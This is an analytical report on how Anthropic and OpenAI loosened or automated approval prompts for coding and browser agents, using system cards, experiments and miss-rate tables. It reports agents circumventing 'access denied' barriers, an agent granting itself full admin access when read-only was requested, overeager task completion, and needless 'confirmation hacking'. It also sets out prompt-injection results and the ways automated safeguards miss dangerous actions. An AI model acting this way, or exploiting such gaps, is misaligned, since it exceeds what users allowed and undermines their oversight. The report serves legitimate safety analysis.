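
A team that stops its test at 9,800 sessions per group should expect about 0.1 serious accidents with the prompt and 0.2 without it. There is roughly a 75% chance that neither group will have any. The team would then report a clear improvement in completed tasks and no serious accidents, even though removing the prompt had doubled the risk of one.

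A large vendor can collect a few million sessions, but it also has to recognise the accidents in them. An agent that deletes a colleague's work may report that it finished the task, and the vendor will count that session as a success in its experiment. The colleague may notice weeks later and never tell the vendor.

In the OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations. Even with that many, they could be confident of finding only behaviour that occurred at a rate of about three in 100,000 or more, and only if their auditing method caught anything that appeared at least ten times.

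A company can get around the problem by making dangerous situations common in the test. Anthropic planted a dangerous command in every session of its study with paid testers. OpenAI built workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, then ran its models with and without a confirmation policy (instructions on when to stop for the user's approval). In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the policy cut the rate of bad outcomes for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 18.8% to 8.0%. By the formula above, about 150 tasks per group would be enough to detect a difference that large.

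For the newer GPT-6 Astra, the policy reduced bad outcomes only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 30,000 tasks per group. As models improve, the measurable benefit of asking shrinks, but each question still takes as long to answer. The policy cut Astra's unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3% but made little difference for other kinds of action, so a team that looked only at the overall rate might drop the confirmation before payments along with the rest.

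Staged tests show how an agent behaves in a dangerous situation, but not how often real users will face one. A team still has to estimate that frequency, and if the estimate is too low, the confirmation prompt will look less valuable than it is.

### Speed as a selling point

The gains from removing prompts are much easier to advertise. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users on auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, but it published no method or control group for that figure. Developers who adopt a new mode early may already be the heaviest users, or may have switched because they had a lot of work waiting. A one-line fix also counts the same as a major feature. Anthropic could have measured the effect more fairly by delaying the new default for a randomly chosen group of accounts. Some increase is plausible, since an agent that waits less finishes sooner, but 25% is not a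 reliable estimate of auto mode's effect.

Vorwerck also reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Auto mode exists to reduce interruptions, so this figure measures the change in the product rather than any gain from it. Anthropic presents the longer runs as a benefit in themselves because they make it more practical to leave a model built for long tasks alone for hours. OpenAI promotes its models in similar terms. The introduction to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety document, describes a model that "asks for less guidance" and "keeps going until it's done".

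A product team that keeps every confirmation prompt may also lose some users to a less safe mode of its own product, or to a competitor's product. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. At Gusto, a software company for small businesses, Anthropic found that frequent prompts were pushing engineers toward bypassing permission checks.

Customers can choose among several competing agents. Anthropic released a test version of an agent that could operate a computer in 2024, and Perplexity and OpenAI have since launched their own, according to Fortune (2026). The published figures on interruptions can't be used to rank these products, because Anthropic's ninefold figure and OpenAI's claim of 200 times fewer stops each compare a vendor's new mode with its own older one.

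When Anthropic compared Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex, it chose to compare their security. It commissioned a test in which none of 720 prompt injection attacks succeeded against its models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex with Auto-review. Anthropic noted that OpenAI had since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change the result. A vendor is more likely to commission and publish a comparison it expects to win, but the choice of security suggests Anthropic thinks customers care about safety as well as speed.

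Vendors also advertise looser safeguards of other kinds. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity. These interventions guard against misuse by the user and are not confirmations, but reducing them appeals to customers in the same way. The two competitors were both preparing to go public, but OpenAI was taking a more cautious tone and limiting the release of Astra.

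Competition could lead two vendors to remove a confirmation prompt even if both would earn more by keeping it. Suppose each earns $100 million with the prompt in place. If one drops it alone, that vendor takes $10 million of business from the other and bears $3 million in extra losses, so it earns $107 million and its rival earns $90 million. If both drop it, neither takes business from the other, both bear the extra losses, and each earns $97 million. Each vendor earns more by dropping the prompt whatever the other does, so both drop it and earn $97 million instead of $100 million.

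The outcome changes if dropping the prompt costs a vendor more than $10 million, or if customers prefer the product that keeps it. Even when competition removes the prompt, users don't necessarily lose, because the time they save may be worth more than the added harm.

People in the industry make a similar argument about AI development in general. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, concludes that the company will not slow frontier development on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. The State of AI recounts a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had joined the company for its safety reputation, said its safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. Neither Mowshowitz nor Coxon was discussing permission prompts, so this evidence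 is indirect.

### How the pressure enters training

Commercial pressure can also affect how a laboratory trains its models. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that developers judge agents mainly by speed, accuracy and throughput and treat human oversight as a separate matter. Many automated tests have no person available to answer questions, so an agent gains nothing by asking a sensible one and may fail the task because it stopped.

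This kind of pressure could produce a fault that OpenAI found when it examined how its models behaved in its own coding work. It attributed misaligned behaviour mostly to "overeagerness to complete the task" and to reading instructions too permissively, with the models assuming that an action was allowed unless someone had clearly forbidden it. In a separate test, OpenAI put models in situations where they had just hit a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. The lower rate suggests that training can reduce overeagerness, though it did not eliminate it in Astra.

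Agents can also ask for confirmation too often, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" in its evaluations of deceptive behaviour. OpenAI removed identifying details from people's conversations with GPT-5.2, had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to each, and used an automated system to label the replies. OpenAI says it uses these evaluations mainly to check that a new model has not become worse. It does not say that it trains models to lower the score for unnecessary confirmations, but a team that tracks this score before each release has a reason to want it to fall.

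Williams and colleagues track what appears to be the same behaviour under the name "confirmation hacking", which they define as seeking needless confirmation or clarification instead of completing the task. In ordinary ChatGPT use, the rate fell from 45.0 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 17.6 with GPT-5.4, a drop of about 61%. Their data excluded Codex, business accounts and products that other developers build on OpenAI's models, so the figures do not show how often a coding agent asks before deleting something.

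A model that has clear instructions and everything it needs can use a question to put off the work while appearing careful, which is deceptive. Needless questions also reduce safety by adding to approval fatigue, so someone who wants confirmations to work should want most of the unnecessary ones removed.

It is hard to decide which questions are unnecessary. Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up old files, and the agent asks whether that includes a folder of photographs. If the user says yes, the question may look unnecessary, even though it was sensible at the time. A laboratory that counts only unnecessary questions will reward a model for guessing. It also has to count the questions the model should have asked and didn't.

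OpenAI measures both needless questions and required confirmations, and the results are mostly reassuring. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both asked for required confirmations in 100% of tests involving financial transactions or high-stakes messages, and in 94% of the more general tests. GPT-5.5 matched them except on high-stakes messages, where it scored 98%. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, needless questions became much rarer in chats, while the rate of required confirmations held steady in tests of computer use. Those are different settings, but if OpenAI had simply trained its models to stop asking, required confirmations should have become rarer too.

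In the health results of the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI found that the model asked for much less background information than GPT-5.2 did. This made its answers more precise when the user had already provided enough, but the model was also worse at asking for information that might be missing, so some users got advice based on incomplete information.

Before GPT-5.4, OpenAI trained a single confirmation policy into the model. It now trains the model to follow a written policy, so outside developers can set their own and OpenAI can update its policy quickly if it finds a problem. OpenAI said that users could eventually set stricter policies for themselves but did not offer that option at launch. Developers who wanted a faster product could therefore loosen the policy before users could make it stricter.

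Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. Developers commonly train models on human feedback. If tired users approve actions without reading them, and a developer treats those approvals as evidence of good behaviour, the next model may learn that people are happy with actions they never examined. This is an argument about what could happen, and it applies only to products whose developers train on such approvals.

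### What pushes the other way

Customers who would bear the losses have good reason to resist the removal of confirmations. Engineers at Nuro hated watching over approval prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous, for security and legal reasons, to let them skip permissions altogether. Before auto mode came out, one engineer built a substitute in which a small model approved the 90% of actions that were routine and sent the sensitive ones to a person. A vendor that wants customers like Nuro has to replace the prompts it removes with another check.

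Large customers can also delay or narrow a change. Anthropic at first left auto mode off by default for Enterprise customers so their administrators could review it. Garner Health, which gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees, turned auto mode on for everyone, but its platform engineering manager configured it not to approve messages to other people. Gusto sends its agents' connections to outside tools through a system that adds its own checks. Anthropic chose Garner Health and Gusto for publicity, so their praise is weak evidence of how well auto mode works. Their precautions are more informative, because Anthropic was selling uninterrupted work and had little reason to mention them.

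People make similar choices when they expect to answer for the result. One Gusto engineer uses auto mode for most work but checks every action by hand when an agent is working on the systems that run the company's live services. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he told Vorwerck. He weighs the delay against the risk of an accident because he would have to deal with both.

But a security team protects its own company. If an agent sends a stranger's private information to the wrong person, much of the loss falls on the stranger, who had no part in buying the product. Legal liability could make the vendor bear some of that loss.

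Reputation can have the same effect when an accident becomes public. In the worked example, the vendor would want to keep the prompt if each accident cost it more than about $20,400. That is a year's revenue from 85 subscribers paying $20 a month, and one widely reported disaster could easily drive away more than 85. But fear of bad publicity protects best against accidents that journalists can easily explain. Most accidents never reach the news, and when one does, readers may blame the user who approved the action or left the agent running.

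Employees can also make a decision harder for a company. As Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to sell shares, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reported that an Anthropic researcher had quit and warned that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives". A resignation like that can embarrass a company in front of investors. An employee who wants to keep a single permission prompt has a harder case to make, because colleagues can point to a rise in completed tasks, while the accident the prompt is meant to prevent may never have happened.

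## Which limits have been loosened since agent products were launched?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both dropped some requirements that a person approve or watch an agent's actions, and both have added automated checks. Claude Code once required approval before every command and now seldom does. OpenAI's first browser agent stopped on email sites when the user looked away, but its current one can keep working after the user closes the computer. The companies explained some of these changes at length and did not explain others.

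### Claude Code's default

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code originally asked for approval of every file change and shell command by default. Anthropic called this "purposefully conservative", but it meant that users could not leave a large task running unattended. By March 2026 they had two alternatives. The "dangerously skip permissions" option turned off the prompts. A sandbox confined the agent, but Anthropic conceded that it took effort to maintain, because each new capability had to be configured and anything that needed network access broke the isolation.

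Auto mode was a third option, and it became the default in stages:

| Date | What changed | Reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Auto mode arrived as an optional preview on the Team plan | Longer tasks with fewer interruptions, at less risk than skipping all checks |
| August 14, 2026 | New sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans began in auto mode | Users approve prompts out of habit, auto mode is at least as safe as an average user, and agents can run longer unattended |
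| Late October 2026 | Auto mode began to roll out as the default in most Claude apps on those plans | No new reason |
| By late November 2026 | Auto mode was the default on every plan, including Enterprise, in the terminal and the VS Code editor | None in the documentation |

Enterprise customers had more time to prepare. In August, Anthropic planned to switch them over within about a month and promised to notify their administrators first. By late November, it listed auto mode as the starting mode for everyone on version 2.1.283 or later, except organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Those organisations' sessions start in Manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise.

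A new default mainly affects people who never chose a mode. Anthropic didn't change the setting for users who had already chosen one, though it asked some of them once whether they wanted to switch. It also stopped charging subscribers on the affected plans for the extra computation that auto mode uses. Anyone who goes back to Manual mode will often be offered auto mode again, because the approval prompt for a shell command now includes a button that approves the command and turns on auto mode.

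### How auto mode decides

In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the action because the role gave more access than the person had requested.

Every action an agent proposes goes through the same sequence:

1. Claude Code applies any written rules. A rule that denies the action blocks it, and a narrow rule that allows the action usually lets it run.
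2. If no rule settles the matter, Claude Code allows actions that only read information, along with most edits to files inside the project. The engineers put searches and file reads on a fixed allowlist because they change nothing.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and the launch of other agents.

The classifier has two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no answer without any reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. On its own, it would block 8.5% of harmless actions, which would make the agent tiresome to use. The second stage therefore runs a slower check on the flagged actions and cuts wrongful blocks to 0.4%. It also allows some dangerous actions the first stage caught, so the agent interrupts users less often but is also less safe.

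Much of the classifier's work is deciding what the user has agreed to. If a user says "you can force-push" (overwrite the history of a shared branch), the classifier blocks the action because the user hasn't named the branch. Once the user names it, the approval covers only that action unless the user says it also covers later ones.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and a person has to answer prompts again. Approving the next action turns auto mode back on. Users cannot change either threshold.

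Random errors alone would rarely trigger this fallback. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions at random, a session would need about 5,000 actions to collect 20 blocks, and three in a row would almost never happen. A session more likely reaches a threshold because the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, or because the agent keeps trying something it shouldn't.

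The fallback matters because each new attempt is another chance for the classifier to make a mistake. Suppose it misses 17% of dangerous actions, as it did in Anthropic's collection of real cases, and each attempt is independent. An agent that makes three attempts has a 43% chance of getting at least one through, and one that makes ten has an 84% chance. Real attempts are often near-copies that tend to get the same answer, so these figures probably exaggerate the danger, but they show why a limit on retries is useful.

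Anthropic has since weakened that limit for scripted runs, where no person is present to answer. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached a threshold. By November, it refused the blocked action but let the agent continue.

### Changes to the rules inside auto mode

Anthropic has both tightened and loosened the limits on what agents can do in auto mode. In March the classifier had more than 20 rules for blocking actions, and by late November the documentation listed about 45 kinds of blocked action. The two lists may categorize actions differently, but many of the entries are specific and some are clearly new. For example, later versions block an agent from reading the credentials of the machine it runs on and from posting a link whose URL contains private content.

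Other changes added a request for the user's permission or a stricter default. Claude now asks the user for permission the first time it tries to read a file outside the project in an interactive session, and the user can forbid such reads from then on. Scripted runs with no chosen mode now start in Manual mode, where Claude Code denies any action that needs approval and hasn't received it. Before version 2.1.302, some of those runs could start in auto mode.

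The main change was to pushes to a project's main branch, which auto mode blocked in March and allowed by November. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask what the user meant. Those questions were never permission prompts, and a classifier cannot fully replace them, because it can stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder but cannot determine which folder the user meant.

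### What Anthropic said in March and in August

In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for careful reviewers. It said the mode was meant for people who had been skipping the checks and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort. It also recommended running it in isolated environments.

In its August announcement, Anthropic compared auto mode only with the average user and reported that it matched or outperformed manual review on every measure. Anthropic left out the recommendation to use an isolated environment and any mention of the careful reviewer. It kept one warning from March, that people should still review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

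The two statements are consistent, because a check can be better than the average user and worse than a careful one. But auto mode was opt-in in March, and from August careful reviewers who had never set a default had to turn it off. Anthropic has not published how many such reviewers there are. Most are presumably among the 38% of users who had neither bypassed the checks nor told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command, and only some of those users read every prompt carefully.

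### OpenAI's browser agents in 2025

OpenAI expected from the start to loosen some of Operator's limits. In January 2025, it said it had tuned the model's refusals to be especially cautious for the first release. On a standard set of chat requests, Operator avoided needless refusals 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model it was based on. OpenAI could therefore make Operator more permissive without making it more dangerous, by reducing its refusals of reasonable requests.

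In May 2025, OpenAI released a version of Operator based on o3. On OpenAI's tests of harmful tasks for agents, needless refusals fell from 30% to 13%, while correct refusals of illicit activities rose from 97% to 100%. OpenAI kept watch mode, which paused Operator on sites such as email when the user became inactive.

In July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with a research tool, a terminal for running code, and connections to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares it with both versions of Operator:

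| Test | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for confirmation when it should have | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 92% | 98% | 89% |

The differences in the first row are too small to show a trend. OpenAI's original confirmation test had 607 tasks, and a score of about 91% on a test that size has a margin of error of roughly 2.3 percentage points. Two such scores would need to differ by about three points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and the largest gap in the row is 1.3 points.

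The scores changed about as much when the measurement was repeated as when the product changed. OpenAI originally reported 92% for the first Operator and 94% for the second, but both figures were lower in the July comparison. It also considers the 91.0% for ChatGPT agent an underestimate, because many of the apparent failures were scoring errors.

Refusals of financial tasks fell from 98% to 89%, so the share of these tasks that the agent failed to refuse rose from 2% to 11%. OpenAI did not give the number of tasks, but a fall of that size would be unlikely to arise by chance if each test had at least 56. The smaller fall from the first Operator's 92% to 89% would be as unlikely only if each test had more than 700.

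If the fall is real, OpenAI may not have meant to loosen the limit. The system card gives no reason for the fall, which could be a side effect of training a model to do much more. ChatGPT agent also did worse than the o3 Operator on two tests of whether a malicious website could extract private data, but better on a test of whether it ignored irrelevant instructions in web pages. The consequences would depend on the other limits. In a separate test, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction, so a user would probably have had a chance to stop a transfer that the agent should have refused.

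These scores measure how often an agent asks for confirmation when OpenAI's policy requires it, so they also do not measure any loosening of the policy itself. If OpenAI shortened the list of actions that need confirmation, the agent could ask half as often and still score 91%.

### Three limits that OpenAI said it might revisit

The ChatGPT agent card attaches the sentence "We may revisit this in the future", or a close variant, to three limits. One was watch mode, which covered sensitive sites where the user had logged in, such as email or a bank. Another restricted the terminal's network access to little more than downloading images and certain datasets. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory, so that an attacker could not use a prompt injection to extract what it had stored about the user.

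OpenAI never announced the end of watch mode. Its help page *ChatGPT agent* still lists watch mode as a safeguard, but now opens with a notice that the product is no longer available. The page directs readers to ChatGPT Work, which has a cloud browser.

The cloud browser initially had tighter limits than ChatGPT agent. According to the July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it worked only on public pages and could not sign in to websites or make payments. A task could continue after the user left, but the browser could not access email accounts, so there was little need for watch mode.

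On August 25, OpenAI began letting the cloud browser sign in to websites, Notebookcheck reported. The current *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes tasks on signed-in sites that continue after the user closes the computer or turns off the phone. OpenAI describes no equivalent of watch mode, so an agent logged in to a utility account can work unattended until it needs information or confirmation. ChatGPT agent would have paused on a similarly sensitive site.

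It was reasonable to leave watch mode out of a browser that couldn't sign in, and later to add sign-in to a browser that people found too limited. Together, these two steps removed the supervision requirement. Diane Vaughan described the same pattern at NASA, where engineers compared each flight with the last one instead of with the original design. It is not public whether anyone at OpenAI made the comparison with its original design.

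OpenAI did add other protections. By default, the browser requires the user's approval before it visits a new website, which ChatGPT agent's browser did not do when Michael and Roesner tested it. Users type passwords into a form that the model cannot see, after a second model has checked the request for signs of phishing. The browser also requires approval before it makes a payment or confirms a booking. But users can turn off the approval requirement for new websites. One setting has ChatGPT assess each address instead, and another, which OpenAI advises against, allows every site.

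It is unclear whether OpenAI has lifted the other two limits, on terminal use and memory. The newest entry in the release notes, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025), is from August 2025 and concerns availability, and neither the terminal restrictions nor memory appears on the help page. OpenAI's later products do use memory alongside agents. According to OpenAI, memory is required for Computer History, a feature that helps ChatGPT recall what a user did in other apps. Computer History is off until the user turns it on, so OpenAI appears to have made memory a user choice instead of banning it, at least for this feature.

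OpenAI also seems to have dropped a ban on file downloads when it moved the agent built into Atlas, its web browser, to other products. *ChatGPT Atlas*, an independent guide, lists restrictions that kept the agent from downloading files, running code in the browser or reaching other programs. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire Atlas and move the agent's features into ChatGPT and Codex, with better support for downloads and logins, according to Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026).

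### Confirmation policies that developers can set

In March 2025, when OpenAI first offered Operator's model to outside developers, it warned about their ability to edit the system message, which contains the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request. A developer could edit it to make the model take actions that OpenAI's policy did not allow. A year later, OpenAI offered developers some of that control as a feature of GPT-5.4.

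OpenAI now gives the model rules about when to ask the user before taking high-risk actions, and the developer can write rules for other actions. OpenAI trains its models to prioritize its own instructions over a developer's. A company that builds an invoicing agent could therefore tell it to update records without asking, but the agent should still ask before any high-risk action covered by OpenAI's rules.

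With GPT-5.4, OpenAI also raised the possibility of letting users set stricter policies for themselves. Its April 2026 description of the same arrangement for GPT-5.5 omitted that possibility, though this does not prove OpenAI had dropped the idea.

Scores on the newer confirmation test have stayed high. GPT-5.3-Codex asked for confirmation before 99% of financial transactions and in 91% of general cases, slightly below the earlier GPT-5.2 model and the later GPT-5.4. Tabbit's *OpenAI system card* (2026), a second-hand summary, gives 98% and 93% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores don't show a decline. But OpenAI rewrote the test for GPT-5.4, so they can't extend the 2025 series. They are also weak evidence about products whose developers have written looser policies, because a model that follows such a policy perfectly will ask less often.

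With the GPT-6 models, OpenAI has added limits while also reducing the need for human involvement. When it released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, OpenAI began monitoring all the tool use the model does for outside customers, looking for signs of misaligned behaviour. It had previously built a similar system for its own staff. OpenAI described the monitoring as an extra layer of protection in case the model's training failed.

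Later that month OpenAI launched dots, which are agents built on Astra. Dots run continuously, each with its own cloud computer and browser. They handle recurring work and follow up by email, text message and Slack. Before the launch, testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for approval. OpenAI then strengthened the confirmation policy, and the fix worked in the scenarios it tested, including cases where the user had told a dot never to ask permission. Because dots work when nobody is watching, the quality of the confirmation policy matters much more than it did for Operator.

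### Codex

OpenAI has changed the procedure for leaving Codex's sandbox more than the sandbox itself. A person used to have to decide whether Codex could do something the sandbox forbids. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced Auto-review, which lets a separate agent decide instead. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox still gives Codex access to the same folders and keeps the network off.

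The swap still reduces how often a person is involved. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustrative snapshot, 720 of 10,000 actions would once have interrupted the user. With Auto-review, the reviewing agent rejected seven of them. Codex found another way to do four of those, and the other three came back to the user. Trębacz and colleagues argue that the old prompts were a hazard because frustrated users gave Codex full access, wrote overly broad exceptions or approved commands they did not understand. They also cite the productivity lost while agents wait for approval.

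Like auto mode in Claude Code, Auto-review began as opt-in. OpenAI later made it easier to turn on. *Codex CLI v0.147.0*, a guide by Daniel Vaughan (2026), describes a new command-line option that turns on Auto-review without editing a settings file. The same August release also stopped Codex from using credentials in projects the user had not marked as trusted.

Other Codex updates in 2026 also loosened some limits and tightened others. In January OpenAI turned on web search by default, although Codex normally uses stored copies of pages instead of fetching them live. In July it added an approval mode called "writes" for connected tools, which *Codex CLI v0.144.0 Release Guide* (Vaughan, 2026) presents as a tighter control for agents that run for hours. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that by the end of August OpenAI had closed a gap in the Linux sandbox. The software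 had sometimes allowed access to a file when it could not work out whether its rules permitted it, and it now refuses access in those cases.

### The record side by side

| Product and limit | At first | Later | Direction and date | Company's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: approvals | A person approves every file change and command | A classifier reviews most actions with real potential for harm | Replaced; default from August 2026 | Habitual approvals; longer unattended work |
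| Claude Code: pushing to the main branch | Auto mode blocks it | Auto mode allows it after checking the content | Loosened between March and November 2026 | None in the documentation |
| Claude Code: repeated blocks in scripted runs | The run ends | The run continues without the blocked action | Loosened between March and November 2026 | None in the documentation |
| Claude Code: actions auto mode blocks | More than 20 rules | About 45 listed kinds of action | Tightened between March and November 2026 | Better protection for secrets and shared data |
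| Codex: leaving the sandbox | A person decides | A second agent decides, if the user chooses | Replaced, April 2026 | Frequent prompts push users to riskier settings |
| Codex: unclear file permissions on Linux | Some requests get through | Codex refuses them | Tightened, August 2026 | Vaughan describes it as hardening |
| OpenAI's browser agents: supervision on sensitive sites | The agent pauses if the user leaves | The cloud browser can continue | Loosened, August 2026 | None in the help page |
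| OpenAI's cloud browser: new websites | ChatGPT agent had no such question | The browser asks by default | Added, 2026 | Control over which sites ChatGPT can access |
| OpenAI's models: when to confirm | One policy, trained into the model | Developers can set their own for lower-risk actions | Loosened in part, March 2026 | Faster corrections; flexibility for developers |
| GPT-6 Astra: monitoring of outside use | No comparable system | OpenAI monitors all use of tools | Added, September 2026 | A further layer if training fails |

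The table covers two companies. Finding out whether the rest of the industry has changed its settings in the same way would require a similar history for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Google's coding agents, which compete for many of the same customers.

The kinds of change are more informative than the number of rows, because one change of default can affect more people than 20 new rules. Most of the loosened limits required a person to be present, answer a question or supervise, while most of the new and tighter ones run in software and take none of the user's time. Commercial pressure would produce this pattern, since users notice interruptions and rarely notice a classifier, but so would a sincere belief that software now does the job better than a person.

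Both companies added protections that no customer would have requested for the sake of speed, so the record does not fit the strongest version of drift, in which limits only ever loosen. It better fits the narrower prediction that companies readily give up human checks and do not always publish a reason.

### Two changes compared

Anthropic's new default and the loss of watch mode both let agents work unattended, but they look very different in terms of evidence, baseline, who bears the risk and whether the change can be reversed.

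Anthropic published its evidence before the default changed. It also stated its baseline, the average user, though this leaves out the careful reviewers it had mentioned in March. If those reviewers stay in auto mode, they face some added risk, as do colleagues whose shared files an agent might damage. People who used to approve everything may be safer. Users can reverse the change immediately. By these tests, the new default looks like a deliberate substitution, and the dispute is over whether the average user was the right baseline.

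OpenAI said in July 2025 that progress on other safeguards and lessons from deployment would guide its decision about watch mode. It may well have had such evidence by August 2026. Its models had become much better at resisting prompt injections, and the cloud browser had new checks. But the help pages that describe the change cite no test and make no comparison with ChatGPT agent. If an unattended agent misreads an email or reveals something private, it could harm the user's correspondents as well as the user. Users can make the browser ask before every new website, or refuse to sign it in to sensitive accounts, but OpenAI describes no setting that makes it stop when the user walks away.

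## Does removing approvals make an agent less safe?

That depends on what replaces them. In an Anthropic test of 1,053 people doing coding work, participants caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands that appeared in permission prompts, while automated review caught 89%. If those figures held in ordinary use, a company that removed the prompts and added nothing would let through about 16% more dangerous commands, while one that switched to automated review would let through 87% fewer. But Anthropic designed, paid for and published the test, and the low human catch rate may be due more to the prompts than to the people reading them.

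### How people treat permission prompts

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August it put the figure at 97%. The rate rose even though a growing share of users were pre-approving routine commands, which should have made the remaining prompts riskier on average and lowered the approval rate. Better models could explain part of the rise, since they propose fewer commands that deserve a refusal, and approval fatigue could explain the rest.

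The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The gap between 39% and 3% suggests that people will read a question and say no when the answer visibly affects their work. It does not measure vigilance, because many of the rejected plans were presumably poor rather than dangerous.

Many users have also turned off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that pre-approved some shell commands. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed any shell command and another 43% whose rules covered interpreters such as Python, which allows nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed. If people caught no dangerous commands in those sessions and 13.6% in the rest, the prompts would stop about one dangerous command in ten overall.

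Practitioners describe the same habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use agents in software work and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and people probably understate that. One interviewee said that after seeing similar requests repeatedly, "after that, I stopped caring". But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This supports removing prompts for routine actions and keeping them for risky ones.

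Even an attentive user may not learn much from an approval prompt, because it shows a command and not its effects, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out. Suppose an agent asks to run an ordinary build command on a project that contains a malicious component. If the user approves, the component reads their private key and changes their terminal settings, though nothing in the prompt gave them a reason to refuse. The paper analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, 158 of which described confirmed harm. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was permanent.

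These reports can't show how often approval prompts work, though. Few people file a bug report about a deletion they refused, so almost all the reports describe failures.

### The tester experiment

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor and had them do coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Anthropic then checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same commands.

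Anthropic published the totals and the number of commands that only one side caught. The other two figures, 137 and 110, follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| The tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either human approval or auto mode could stop a command, the two together would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. The gain is small because the testers refused only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. To get the extra 0.6 percentage points, someone would have to answer every prompt in every session.

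Letting a person overrule the classifier would be much worse. If a command were stopped only when it failed both checks, just 137 of the 1,053 would have been stopped. Claude sometimes asks the user to approve an action after auto mode blocks it. People may well consider these requests more carefully than the testers did, because they are rarer than ordinary prompts and follow a block, but the protection then depends on that care.

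Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the most obvious explanation for the decline, but it does not explain why people who had seen only a few prompts still approved about 83% of commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous. They may have been used to approving prompts in their ordinary work, not understood the commands, or not cared what happened in a test environment.

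With this many testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. Anthropic omits two details that matter more. It does not say how many different commands it used. If it used only a few dozen, the 89% comes from a few dozen separate tests of the classifier, no matter how many people saw each command. It also does not say how it chose when to insert the command, so the testers who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier workers from the start.

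### How much automated review misses

The tester study is one of several measurements of auto mode's miss rate, the share of dangerous actions that a check lets through. The answer varies with the kind of danger:

| Test | Miss rate | What the test contained |
|---|---|---|
| Real overreach, March 2026 | 17% | 52 actions from sessions at Anthropic |
| Simulated data leaks, March 2026 | 5.7% | 1,000 generated attempts, many of them disguised |
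| Tester study, August 2026 | 11% | Clearly dangerous commands |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, August 2026 | 12%, then 7% after fixes | Synthetic attacks built to find weaknesses |

The first row is the closest to ordinary use but also the least certain. Its 17% represents nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the history of a shared branch. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

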